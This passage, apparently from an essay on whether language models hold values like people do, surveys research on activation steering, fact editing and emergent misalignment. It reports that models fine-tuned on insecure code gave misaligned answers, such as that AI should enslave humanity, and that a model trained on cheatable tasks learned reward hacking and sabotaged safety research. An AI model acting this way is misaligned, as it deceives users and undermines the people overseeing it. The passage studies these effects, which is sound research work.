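The values a language model favours can also vary with the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values that models favoured in short decisions about everyday dilemmas with those they put first in longer answers. In five families of small models, the two agreed only weakly, so a model's short answers were a poor guide to the values it would stress in long ones. Training the models to follow human preferences improved the agreement modestly.

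Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity while it is running, without changing its weights. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns of internal activity associated with ten values, such as equality and courage, in six openly available models. When they strengthened or weakened one of these patterns, the models made different choices in concrete situations but still interpreted abstract descriptions of the value in the same way.

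This resembles the patients with frontotemporal dementia who could still say what was wrong but no longer acted on it, though the design of the tasks may explain the result. For the concrete tasks, the researchers left out cases in which the model's answer was already one-sided, but they describe no such filter for the abstract task. If a description of courage is obviously about courage, the model's answer would start out one-sided and be hard to shift. The abstract task also tested whether a model could recognise a value, which is possible without holding that value.

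### Changing the weights

Experiments on editing facts show how far a small change to a language model's weights can spread. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Roi Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested several editing methods on about 5,000 edits. For example, a model edited to state that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also state that Lily-Rose Depp is Jack's sister. The methods did not reliably update such related facts, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

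In *MQuAKE*, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023) edited facts in language models, then asked questions that required linking several facts, including at least one they had edited. Before the edits, GPT-J answered about 43 per cent of these questions correctly. After they edited it with one of the leading methods, it gave the new facts when asked directly but answered only about 8 per cent of the linked questions correctly.

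In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Wanli Yang and colleagues (2024) found that with some methods, a single edit to a model could occasionally ruin its performance on a wide range of tasks. So an edit may damage unrelated abilities even when it fails to change what logically follows from the edited fact. If a language model's commitments formed a web like Levi's, in which each is answerable to all the others, we would expect an edit to change those consequences and leave unrelated abilities intact.

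Retraining a language model on one narrow kind of conduct can change how it answers questions on other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked it about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the retrained model gave answers the researchers call misaligned about 20 per cent of the time. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity, or it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6 per cent of the time.

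The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's motives. In another version of the training data, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later found the same effect in models retrained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, tiny by current standards.

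Misalignment can also arise without anyone writing bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat to get a high score. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage safety research in 12 per cent of the tests for such sabotage. When the researchers told the model in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

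### A web of commitments or a shared character

Retraining may have reversed one commitment, not to harm users through bad code, and the commitments connected to it in the web may have changed as a result. Alternatively, the model's answers may have a common cause, as with the thermometers. A model may produce many different answers from one character or manner of responding, and retraining may have changed that character. The answers would then change together even if none of them supported any other.

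Several findings favour a shared character. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, identified a single pattern of internal activity in one misaligned model. Suppressing that pattern also removed most of the misaligned answers from models retrained on different data. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern that is most active on text from morally dubious characters and that strongly affects how misaligned a model's answers are. Retraining the model on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal answers.

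*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) describes the clearest case, which does not involve harm. A model retrained on outdated names for birds sometimes answered questions on unrelated subjects as though it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as an important recent invention. An old name for a bird gives no support to a belief about telegraphs, but the two are connected because the same sort of person would write both.

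"Style" is too narrow a word for this if it means only tone or vocabulary. Saying that the flawed code was for a computer security class changed only the reason for writing it, and that was enough to prevent most of the effect. According to the shared-character account, a model learns from the examples what kind of assistant would behave this way. Permission to cheat works in the same way, since an assistant that cheats with permission need not be dishonest in general.

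A defender of the web could reply that permission removes the conflict between cheating and honesty, so there is no conflict to spread. That would explain the class and the permission, but not the birds. A model may also have both a shared character and direct links between particular commitments. To look for direct links, researchers could retrain several copies of a model on different narrow tasks and check whether the most closely related commitments changed most, after allowing for the general change in character.

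About 80 per cent of the retrained GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, so it didn't simply exchange one set of values for another. Its behaviour is closer to the sampling model, in which a lasting change alters how often each answer appears. It also resembles frontotemporal dementia, in which many commitments can weaken together.

### How far the comparison goes

Language models learned from text that people wrote, so similarities between their answers and people's are not independent evidence about how minds work. If a model's scores form a circle like Schwartz's, it may have learned the pattern from the writing of millions of people whose values follow it, or from articles about Schwartz. Its developers also trained it to favour some answers over others, which may be why it defends universalism more firmly than power.

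A questionnaire written for people may not measure the same thing in a model. Schwartz's questionnaire describes people, for example someone who seeks every chance to have fun, and asks how similar the respondent is to each one. The nurse can answer by recalling her last few weekends, but a model has no weekends to recall, and its low score for hedonism may only mean that its training discouraged it from claiming to enjoy itself. The correlation between scores and choices was weak in people as well as in models, so it doesn't prove that the questionnaire fails for models.

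It is also unclear who or what would hold a language model's values. The nurse is one person with one memory, so if she defends power in a debate, she will later remember that she didn't mean it. The same model weights can produce a security official in one conversation and a civil-rights campaigner in another. Refusing to trade a value for money also has no obvious counterpart in a model, since a model that turns down £500 gives up nothing it could have spent.

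The philosopher Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026) gives another reason not to treat a model's steady answers as commitments. In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, he argues that having a commitment takes more than a disposition to comply with it. The holder must also be ready to accept criticism for falling short and to try to do better. A model can apologise when a user catches it in a lie, but the apology may be just another disposition. He also doubts that researchers can currently tell what a model believes from its internal activity, because methods that seem to detect belief can fail when "not" is added to a sentence.

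He proposes a test of behaviour instead. Someone with a commitment should find another way to pursue it, as well as she can, when her own limitations change. If the nurse lost her voice, she would write the widow a note or ask a colleague to speak for her. To test a language model in the same way, researchers would take away its usual means of giving an honest answer, such as access to a patient's records, and see whether it found another way to be honest or made something up.
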